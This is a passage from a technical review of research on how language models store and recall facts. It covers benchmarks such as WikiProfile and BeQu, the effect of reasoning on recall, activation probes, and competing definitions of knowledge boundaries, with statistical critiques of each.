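| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
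| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

By this measure, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, store 95 to 98 percent of the facts but can't directly recall 26 to 34 percent. GPT-5.2 stores 92 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for such models is now recall, not storage.

The storage test seems to miss few facts that a model can easily recall. For fewer than 0.5 percent of facts, the model failed both storage tasks but answered all four questions correctly without thinking.

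Facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages were especially hard to recall, although they were nearly as likely to be stored as facts from popular pages. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the least viewed fifth of the facts and 99.5 percent of the most viewed fifth. Among the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

The other difficulty was answering questions that reverse a fact. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it stores, but both reverse questions for only 74 percent. This fits the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". For example, it may say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

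When the same questions were asked with four answer options, the reverse versions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. That is plausible, but a model can also choose the right option by ruling out the others, which takes less knowledge than naming the band.

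### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and less than 20 percent of the facts that failed the storage test. This difference suggests that thinking helps a model reach facts it already stores. However, facts that a model can't produce even with a whole passage to help it are probably harder in general, so some difference would be likely anyway.

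Thinking improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones (by 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro), but there were more rare facts left to recover. Of the facts the model had failed to recall directly, it recovered about 55 percent of the rare ones and 73 percent of the popular ones.

Recalling these facts requires no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, turned thinking on and off in the same models. They found two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

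One reason reasoning helps is that it gives the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on a set of simple questions about people, places and works. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and on SimpleQA Verified, 4,096 tokens or more of filler helped less than 2,048 did.

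The other mechanism is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. It again answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead. In effect, the model's reasoning had provided some of the context that WikiProfile's storage tasks provide.

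Thinking has an advantage over gradient search for bringing out facts, because the model never receives the correct answer as a target. But false facts in the reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

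They also found that thinking increases the chance of at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts, but more varied guessing could have the same effect. Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence against guessing. With thinking, models trained to reason were more often correct in most or all of their eight responses, whereas varied guessing would mainly produce occasional correct answers. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to think step by step, showed the pattern expected from guessing. They gave at least one correct response more often, but were consistently correct less often.

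Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that even models trained to reason do not produce their best reasoning for recalling facts by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

### One success against four

The difference between 95 percent stored and 62 percent directly recalled looks like a measure of how much a model can't reach. But the two figures follow different rules, since a fact needs one success in two tasks to count as stored and four successes in four to count as known. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of passing every task, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent:

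share stored = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

share known = *p*⁴

If *p* is 80 percent, the model appears to store 96 percent of the facts and know 41 percent. The gap is 55 points, although the passage makes no difference to this model. Adding tasks widens the gap further:

| Storage tasks | Questions | Share stored | Share known | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 96% | 64% | 32 |
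| 2 | 4 | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 59 |
| 8 | 8 | over 99.9% | 17% | 83 |

A researcher could therefore make the recall problem look almost as large as they liked by writing more questions. Calderon and colleagues have good reasons to use the existential standard for storage and the universal standard for knowledge, but the difference between the two figures reflects both the missing passage and the stricter rule.

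Real results are not independent, so the rules have a smaller effect than in the table, but the effect is still visible in GPT-5's results. Of the facts it stores, GPT-5 fails at least one direct question for 17 percent and at least one reverse question for 26 percent. If failing any question in either direction counts as not knowing the fact, the share it doesn't know rises to about 35 percent. That share would be 39 percent if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, so the two directions are almost independent.

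The same objection applies to the claim that the main problem with rare facts is poor recall. Suppose the chance of passing a task is 93 percent for popular facts and 77 percent for rare ones, again with or without the passage. The shares stored would be 99.5 and 94.7 percent, almost exactly what Calderon and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro. The shares known would be 75 and 35 percent, a larger gap than the one they measured. A single difference in difficulty can therefore produce both a small gap in storage and a large gap in recall.

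It also weakens the conclusion about scale. As Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that are stored but not directly recalled rises from about 13 to 40 percent. In the independent model, that share rises from 19 percent at *p* = 10 percent to 69 percent at *p* = 50 percent, then falls to 18 percent at *p* = 95 percent. Errors would seem to move from storage to recall even if a language model were simply getting better at every task.

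The objection does not affect several results, because both sides of each comparison were judged by the same rule. Rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones under the same four-question rule, whatever the cause. The comparison of direct and reverse questions requires two successes in each direction, and gave the same result when the researchers included facts that failed the storage test. The comparison of consistency with and without thinking uses the same questions and thresholds for both. The 40 to 65 percent recovered by thinking is slightly less secure, because some of the facts that passed on this second attempt might also have passed if the researchers had repeated the questions without thinking.

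The storage figure stays close to saturation for the leading models when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so luck in sampling alone doesn't explain why it is high. With eight graded responses, the 0.99 threshold requires all eight to be correct on at least one storage task.

WikiProfile already contains the material for a fairer comparison. In one storage task, the passage is followed by what is essentially one of the direct questions. Comparing pass rates for that question with and without the passage would apply the same rule to both and leave the passage as the main difference.

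### Does the passage give the answer away?

A passage can help a model recall a fact, but it can also help the model guess. The median passage in WikiProfile is 100 words long, easily long enough to contain hints.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject, for example, "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence saying an airline is based in Johannesburg. Further checks removed answers that follow from common sense or already appear in the text. Only 36 percent of candidate answers passed these checks.

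The examples in the instructions suggest that the filter was not very strict. One acceptable passage describes a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted "the opening and closing ceremonies of the …", where the answer is "first modern Olympics". A model that stored nothing about the stadium could guess this. In another example, from the instructions for writing questions, the question is what the press calls an American football rule that bans a certain tackle, and the answer is "The Roy Williams Rule". The passage describes the tackle as closely associated with Roy Williams, but the question alone doesn't mention him. These examples come from trial material that isn't in the benchmark, but they show how a passage can supply a clue that the question lacks.

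The researchers also reviewed some facts by hand, concentrating on those with a question that all four leading models used for this check had failed. Although this is a good way to find faulty questions, it is poorly suited to finding passages that make the answer too easy.

The paper reports no control with facts that a model can't have stored, which would measure how often a model can guess the answer from the passage. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, provides a rough substitute. It passed the storage test for only 14 percent of the facts, so most passages don't give the answer away to a weak model. A stronger model would guess better, and testing it on passages about events after its training ended would show how much better.

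Even a high rate of guessing would not overturn the main result for the leading models. If GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it doesn't store, the estimated share of facts it stores would fall from 95 to about 91 percent. Guesses would account for about 5 points of the 34 percent of facts that appear stored but not directly recalled. For Gemma 3 27B, the same rate of guessing would lower the estimated share of stored facts from 76 to 53 percent.

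Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint and did include a control for guessing. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions. But the hint itself contains information, so someone who never learned which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after being told that the name starts with "P".

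The control paired questions that have the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of the other's. The tokens were matched so that the model assigned about equal probability to the right and wrong starts beforehand. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 74 percent of cases after the right start and in 78 percent after the wrong one, so a changed answer is not evidence of storage. However, the four models in this test continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

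If a model always favored the right start for stored facts and had no preference otherwise, these figures would mean that it stored 20 to 33 percent of the answers. This estimate is rough, since partial knowledge could also make one start seem more natural. The control covered hard cases, in which the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. A similar control for WikiProfile would show how many of its stored facts are more than good guesses.

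### One stored fact or several?

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, present evidence against the picture suggested by the title *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which each fact has one place in the model that some questions reach and others don't. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and tested them in six formats, including completion, open questions and multiple choice. If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a fact that worked in one format should also work in any other that the model had learned to handle, but it did not in 47.9 percent of the cases they could test.

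That figure may overstate the separation. The researchers counted a format as learned once the model could answer correctly on a quarter of the facts in it, so the model may have failed in some cases because it had only partly learned the format.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of internal components that the model needs for that combination but not for others. When OLMo 2 7B was tested on countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy fell by no more than 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

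A recall failure in WikiProfile could therefore mean that the model stores a fact in a form that helps it continue an article but not answer a question. In that case, more training on questions might have to add something to the parameters, not just improve access to what is already there. The experiment doesn't establish this for WikiProfile, because the researchers left out plain completion when they searched for components.

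Their results suggest that step-by-step reasoning also helps by letting the model use what it stores for several formats at once. With Gemma 2 9B and facts about landmarks, switching off the components for one format reduced direct accuracy in that format by 20 to 72 percent, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12 to 30 percent. Switching off the most damaging components for a different format reduced direct accuracy by at most 8 percent, but accuracy with reasoning by 11 to 31 percent.

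### Asking for everything the model knows

WikiProfile can only test facts that its authors chose to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead names a subject and tells the model to list every fact it knows about that subject. Its benchmark, BeQu, covers 10,000 subjects, and the main comparison of 20 models uses 500 of them. A grading model compares each list with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model's list covers.

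| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 |

No model covered more than 35 percent of the facts in BeQu, although Gemini 3 Flash passed WikiProfile's storage test for 97 percent. These results are compatible because WikiProfile tests for one particular fact and supplies a passage that leads up to it, while BeQu doesn't specify which facts to mention. BeQu's prompt also sets an expectation of 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for others, but the sources contain an average of 110 per subject. A low BeQu score is therefore weak evidence that facts are missing from the parameters.

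Some models also declined to answer by returning an empty list. GPT-5.4 did this for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 lists empty at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest, and its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning setting made little difference to the overall score. This is consistent with the benefits of thinking in WikiProfile, since a model that can list whichever facts it recalls easily has less need to search for one that is hard to recall.

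Wording also affects the results of open requests. When Giordano and Razniewski required GPT-5.4 to use a standard vocabulary with a fixed list of relations, its recall fell to 11.7 percent. Asking Llama 4 Scout first which relations apply to a subject, and then about each one separately, raised its combined score for precision and recall from 0.11 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

BeQu includes the kind of control that WikiProfile lacks. The researchers asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

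## Do a model's internal activations show what it stores?

A model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt, contain much more information than the words it produces. If a probe could find "Florence" in them while the model answers "Rome", researchers might not need to search for a wording that gets the model to say it. But the model computes its activations anew for every prompt, unlike its parameters, so they can change with the wording too. Most probes also have to learn what to look for from labeled examples.

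### Ranking answers instead of generating them

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a model's scores rank possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

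One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows three scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
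| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but it gave both correct answers less than a 50 percent chance of being right. It would have rejected both if used as a true-or-false test with a 50 percent cut-off.

The main experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The candidates came from 1,000 sampled answers per question, plus the reference answer if the model had not produced it. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama 3. In a smaller test on Qwen3 32B, the gap was 12.5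 percent.

For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. If the probe is detecting stored facts, even 1,000 samples miss some of them. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the reference answer had always been among them.

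Gekhman and colleagues tested only one wording of each question, so their results don't show that activations are less sensitive to wording. The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labeled questions, while the three external scores had no training. Asking the model to check an answer worked better than either score based on the probability of generating it, so a better checking prompt might narrow the gap further.

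The researchers tried to keep the probe from learning facts from its labels by testing it on people and things that weren't in the training questions and by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess. But the probe could still have learned what correct answers look like. Its correct examples all matched the database's reference answers exactly, while its wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd text. If the probe learned to prefer tidy names, it would also favor a reference answer that the researchers had added by hand. Adding another person's spouse by hand as a false candidate would show how much this matters.

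### Three ways to read the same activations

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared several ways of reading activations. Their paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, has the same main title as the one by Sok and colleagues. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as a failure if the model's top choice, ignoring tokens such as punctuation, was not the first token of the correct answer.

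For each failure, they checked whether the correct token could be decoded from the middle layers. To count, it had to outscore a set of up to eight decoys, all answers to other questions about the same relation. The table gives the range across the eight models.

| Reader | How it works | Failures it could decode |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own output step to a middle layer | 23–42% |
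| Tuned reader | Learns to convert a middle layer's activations into final ones, without seeing correct answers | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | Learns from other questions to distinguish correct answers from decoys | 27–31% |
| All three readers | | 10–16% |
| Control probe | Trained with a random candidate marked as correct | 10–15% |

The control result is close to chance, since a random ranking of nine candidates puts the correct one first 11 percent of the time. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so it was detecting a real signal.

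The readers often disagree about which answers are decodable. For Llama 3.1 8B, they decoded 36, 43 and 30 percent of the failures, but all three decoded the same answer in only 13 percent. Independent readers with those rates would overlap on about 5 percent, so there is some common signal. But a list of the facts a model stores would be quite different depending on which reader was used to make it. Ruscio and Thompson therefore describe an answer as decodable by a particular reader, not as known.

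A decodable answer can also be a guess, such as "Rome" for someone with an Italian-sounding name. The decoys share the relation but need not be Italian cities, so they don't rule out such a guess.

### Pushing the right answer to the top

Ruscio and Thompson then asked what keeps a decodable answer from winning. The outcome depends on a margin:

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival

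They edited the final activations to give the correct token the score typical of the model's successful answers. Suppose the correct token, "Florence", scores 12 and "Rome" scores 14. An edit that raises "Florence" to 16 may also raise "Rome" to 15, because the model represents the two tokens in partly similar ways, and "Florence" then wins by 1. If "Rome" had started at 16, it would have risen to 17 and still won.

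The edit made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 83 to 92 percent of failures, compared with at most 0.6 percent for random edits of the same size. This is not evidence that the model stored the answers, because a researcher has to know the answer in advance to make the edit, as in a gradient search for a single fact, and could use the same method to promote "Naples" instead of the correct answer.

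Ruscio and Thompson compared failures that started with similar margins and found that the edit succeeded 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the logit lens could decode the answer. The edit should have succeeded more often on these failures if the models had been close to outputting the decodable answers. A correct first token also didn't guarantee a correct answer. After the edit, the models gave the complete correct answer for only 31 to 38 percent of the failures.

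Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, the program applied one processing step twice, which distorted the activations. For one Qwen model, the distorted activations pointed to the model's real top token in only 16 percent of cases. That version reported that editing the answer's support almost never changed the model's choice. In the corrected version, which also uses different prompts, editing it changes the choice in 91 percent of failures.

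### Moving activations from one wording to another

The most direct evidence about wording comes from questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. Ruscio and Thompson tried four prompt formats without changing the question itself. One included an instruction to give a short factual answer, and the others differed in details such as "Q:" and "A:" labels or the words "The answer is" after the question. Among 500 questions, they found between 18 and 45 suitable pairs of correct and incorrect answers, depending on the model.

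For each pair, they ran the successful prompt and saved the activations at its last position, three quarters of the way through the layers. They put these activations into the same place in the failing run, then ran the remaining layers. As a control, they used activations from a successful prompt about a different fact. The table shows how often the correct first token ranked first.

| Model | Pairs | Same fact | Different fact |
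|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 88.9% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28 | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 | 83.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 22 | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18 | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 25 | 80.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for every model except Qwen 2.5 3B, which had the fewest pairs. Five newer Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, gave similar results (67 to 90 percent for the same fact and 0 to 23 percent for a different one).

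The control shows that it isn't enough for the activations to come from a successful prompt. In most of these cases, the last quarter of the layers could still produce the right answer under the failing format if they received the right input. So the format usually caused the error earlier, by changing their input.

This supports the idea that a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly because of the wording. But the transfer adds little to the evidence the successful prompt had already provided. By three quarters of the way through the model, the activations may already favor the answer, so moving them can amount to copying the answer. A lucky guess would probably transfer just as well. The method also needs a wording that works, so it can't reveal facts that no tested wording brings out.

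### Does a probe's verdict stay the same when the question is reworded?

In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary probes respond too much to irrelevant features of a prompt. When they added a retrieved document to each question, the activations clustered by whether a document was present, not by whether the answer was correct.

Their alternative uses gradients, though not to search for a prompt. For each layer, the program computes how the parameters would have to change to make the model's output more certain or its own answer more probable. It then estimates how many independent directions that change involves, compared with the activations themselves:

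rank ratio = effective number of directions in the gradient / effective number of directions in the activations

A small neural network receives the ratios from all layers and predicts whether the model can answer the question. It is trained on labels based on the model's own answers. On most of the datasets, Wang and colleagues label a question answerable if at least 80 percent of sampled answers are correct and unanswerable if at most 20 percent are, and they drop the rest. If the model stores a fact but the question's wording rarely elicits it, the question is still labeled unanswerable. The network therefore learns to predict whether the model will answer a particular wording correctly, rather than whether it stores the fact.

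To test stability, they had another model paraphrase the questions and kept only the pairs where the paraphrase didn't change whether the answer was correct. This holds the labels fixed, which is reasonable for testing a predictor of success, but it removes every case where the wording mattered, and those cases would have been the most informative about storage. If the model recalls a fact with one wording and misses it with another, a detector of storage should give the same result both times, while a detector of likely success should give different results.

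Even on the retained pairs, paraphrasing changed the detectors' accuracy. The largest relative change was 9.6 percent for GRADE and 15.8 percent for Align-P, an existing probe that reads activations. For a detector that is right 80 percent of the time, these changes would be about 8 and 13 percentage points. Other changes were much smaller. On one set of math problems, accuracy changed by less than 1 percent for both methods. As with models' own answers, a detector's verdicts on individual questions could change even if its average accuracy stayed steady.

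### Is the probe reading the model or the question?

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might just be detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor et al., 2026) tests this by training a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's success equally well, the prediction doesn't depend on anything specific to the first model.

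They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly higher than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is calculated similarly to K, but it compares different questions instead of different answers to the same question.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the difference in AUC relative to the best other model was +0.018 for Gemma 2 9B, zero for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.010 for Qwen 2.5 7B. One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions, so predicting one model's success mostly predicts another's.

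Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On TriviaQA, the models' own activations now had an advantage of 0.034 for Gemma, 0.018 for Llama and 0.015 for Qwen. This advantage grew in the deeper layers, as expected if it comes from recalling facts. On math problems there was no consistent advantage.

Activations carry some information about what a particular model can recall, but most of a probe's success can come from other signals. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy. They may largely be detecting how familiar a name is, and a composer's name can appear many times in the training data without the model storing the composer's birthplace.

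Question difficulty is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, because it can't help a probe rank several answers to the same question. A tie between two models' probes doesn't prove that a fact is missing, since both models may store it.

Wrong answers based on familiar associations can also look like correct ones in a model's activations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish false answers with no basis in the parameters from those that come from strong but misleading associations. Standard detectors easily caught the first kind, which had distinctive activations, but failed on the second, whose activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. If a model says a Florentine composer was from Rome because it has learned to associate the two, a probe may therefore show that the answer comes from the model's parameters but not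 that it is false.

### How much do activations add to the output?

*Inside-Out* used untrained external scores, so it does not show whether a trained program could get the same information from a model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested outputs more fairly by training a baseline on the prompt, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities, and how consistent the model is when asked repeatedly. They then added a probe's score and measured the improvement in AUC at detecting errors.

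The questions were about cybersecurity and came in two forms. In the open task, the model was given a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalog number. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Outputs only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
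| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the open task, activations alone detected errors very well, but combining them with the outputs improved detection very little over the outputs alone. On the multiple-choice task, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its responses. Some of the information the probe had seemed to add was therefore available in Llama's written explanations.

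The gains on the open task are tiny partly because the baseline was already 0.971, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.029. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains are similar on both tasks, at roughly 14 percent for the open task and 16 to 17 percent for multiple choice (using Llama's fuller baseline).

The open task is also a poor test of stored facts. Li and colleagues counted a response as an error only if it contained a catalog number that doesn't exist, so a response that gave a real number for the wrong weakness would pass. These errors were easy to detect from the outputs, and for Qwen the catalog numbers alone gave an AUC of 0.983. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to recall, and there the activations added information that the baseline missed.

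### What a probe can learn from its labels

A trained probe can learn from its labels, much as a tuned prompt can learn from its training facts. It doesn't take many labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used only 50 multiple-choice questions to find a pattern in the activations that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones:

direction = average of (activations with the correct answer − mean activations with the wrong answers)

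Their program answers a new question by picking the option whose activations point furthest in this direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored up to 32 percentage points higher on factual tests than choosing the most probable option. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29–40 percent to 72–81 percent.

Fifty labeled questions with four options each convey at most 100 bits, which is far too little to supply the answers to hundreds of new questions but enough to convey a general rule, such as a preference for longer or more cautious answers. The gains on new questions therefore show that the direction captures something useful, but not that it is stored knowledge.

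The directions also depended on the test that supplied the labels. In two of the three smaller models, the directions for school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles to one another. A direction learned from the science questions worked on related factual subjects but not on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The directions could also differ because correct answers differ from wrong ones in different ways on each test. In either case, what the probe measures depends on the labels used to train it.

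Random labels are only a partial control for this, because they also remove patterns that help with guessing. Ruscio and Thompson's trained probe might learn that some answers are correct more often than others, which their control probe can't learn.

The invented authors that Chen and colleagues used to test soft prompts would make a better control. A researcher could train a probe on questions about real people, then apply it to the invented authors in two copies of a model, only one of which had learned about them. Any cases where the probe ranked the designated answers above matched false ones in the copy that had not would be false finds. Any additional success in the other copy would have to come from what the training changed.

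## Is there a sharp line between known and unknown facts?

A model's answers about a given fact vary, but the idea of a knowledge boundary assumes that the model either can or can't produce that fact. Researchers therefore have to decide how often the answers must be right before the fact counts as known, and they have done so in several incompatible ways.

### Four definitions

Yin and colleagues, who designed PGDC, start from the set of all possible wordings of a fact. They choose a threshold ε above 0.5 and no higher than 1, and sort facts by P, the probability of the correct answer:

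- prompt-agnostic: P > ε for every wording
- unanswerable: P < ε for every wording
- prompt-sensitive: all other facts

The first and third classes together lie inside the boundary. Taken literally, the formula also requires every accepted answer to pass the threshold. A fact with the accepted answers "UK" and "Britain" could then never be prompt-agnostic, because two answers can't both have a probability above 0.5. This is probably a notation error, since one correct answer is enough in the rest of the paper.

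Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey, distinguish the wordings that someone has tested from all possible wordings. They define four types:

- prompt-agnostic known: P > ε for every tested wording
- prompt-sensitive known: P > ε for at least one possible wording, and P < ε for at least one tested wording
- model-specific unknown: P < ε for every possible wording
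- model-agnostic unknown: no question with a correct answer exists, because humans don't know the fact either

They give no value for ε. A few tests can show that a fact belongs to the first type, but no number of tests can show that it belongs to the third. PGDC has the same problem with unanswerable facts.

Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their categories by a fixed test. Their scheme, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts by the greedy and randomly sampled answers that PaLM 2 gave when prompted with each of ten sets of worked examples.

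| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | – | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | – | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

SliCK never rewords the question, so it measures sensitivity to the examples in the prompt, not to rewording. One correct answer among 160 randomly sampled answers is enough to make a fact WeaklyKnown, so that category may include lucky guesses. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses SliCK and treats any later success on Unknown facts as new learning, which is correct only if the model had not already stored them.

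*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) adapts SliCK to eight randomly sampled answers per question. A fact is known if at least 75 percent of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25 percent are, and unknown otherwise. A fact with one correct answer in eight therefore counts as unknown, although that answer could make it WeaklyKnown under SliCK.

### One fact under each definition

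A model might give the correct answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under six wordings of the same fact. In this example, ε is 0.7 for the two schemes that need it. For SliCK, the six wordings replace the ten sets of examples, and we assume that the greedy answer is wrong for the last wording. Aijaz and colleagues use only one wording per language, so their label depends on which wording that is.

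| Scheme | Label | Label with a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | prompt-sensitive | unanswerable |
| Li and colleagues | prompt-sensitive known | model-specific unknown, unless an untested wording works |
| SliCK | MaybeKnown | MaybeKnown (no threshold to change) |
| Aijaz and colleagues, wording with 0.9 | known | weak |
| Aijaz and colleagues, wording with 0.6 | weak | weak |
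| Aijaz and colleagues, wording with 0.1 | unknown | unknown |

With the higher threshold, the fact counts as unanswerable under Yin and colleagues' definition, even though the model answers correctly nine times out of ten with the best wording.

In practice, researchers often estimate these probabilities from a few answers, which adds noise. Consider a test that requires a majority of eight answers to be correct, like the one in WikiProfile. If the true success rate is 0.5, the chance of passing is:

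P(at least 5 correct out of 8) = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 36 percent

If a researcher ran this test twice, the two results would differ 46 percent of the time. The next table gives the chance of each result for several true success rates, including those in the example.

| True rate | Passes majority test | Known (6–8 correct) | Weak (2–5) | Unknown (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |
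| 0.3 | 6% | 1% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

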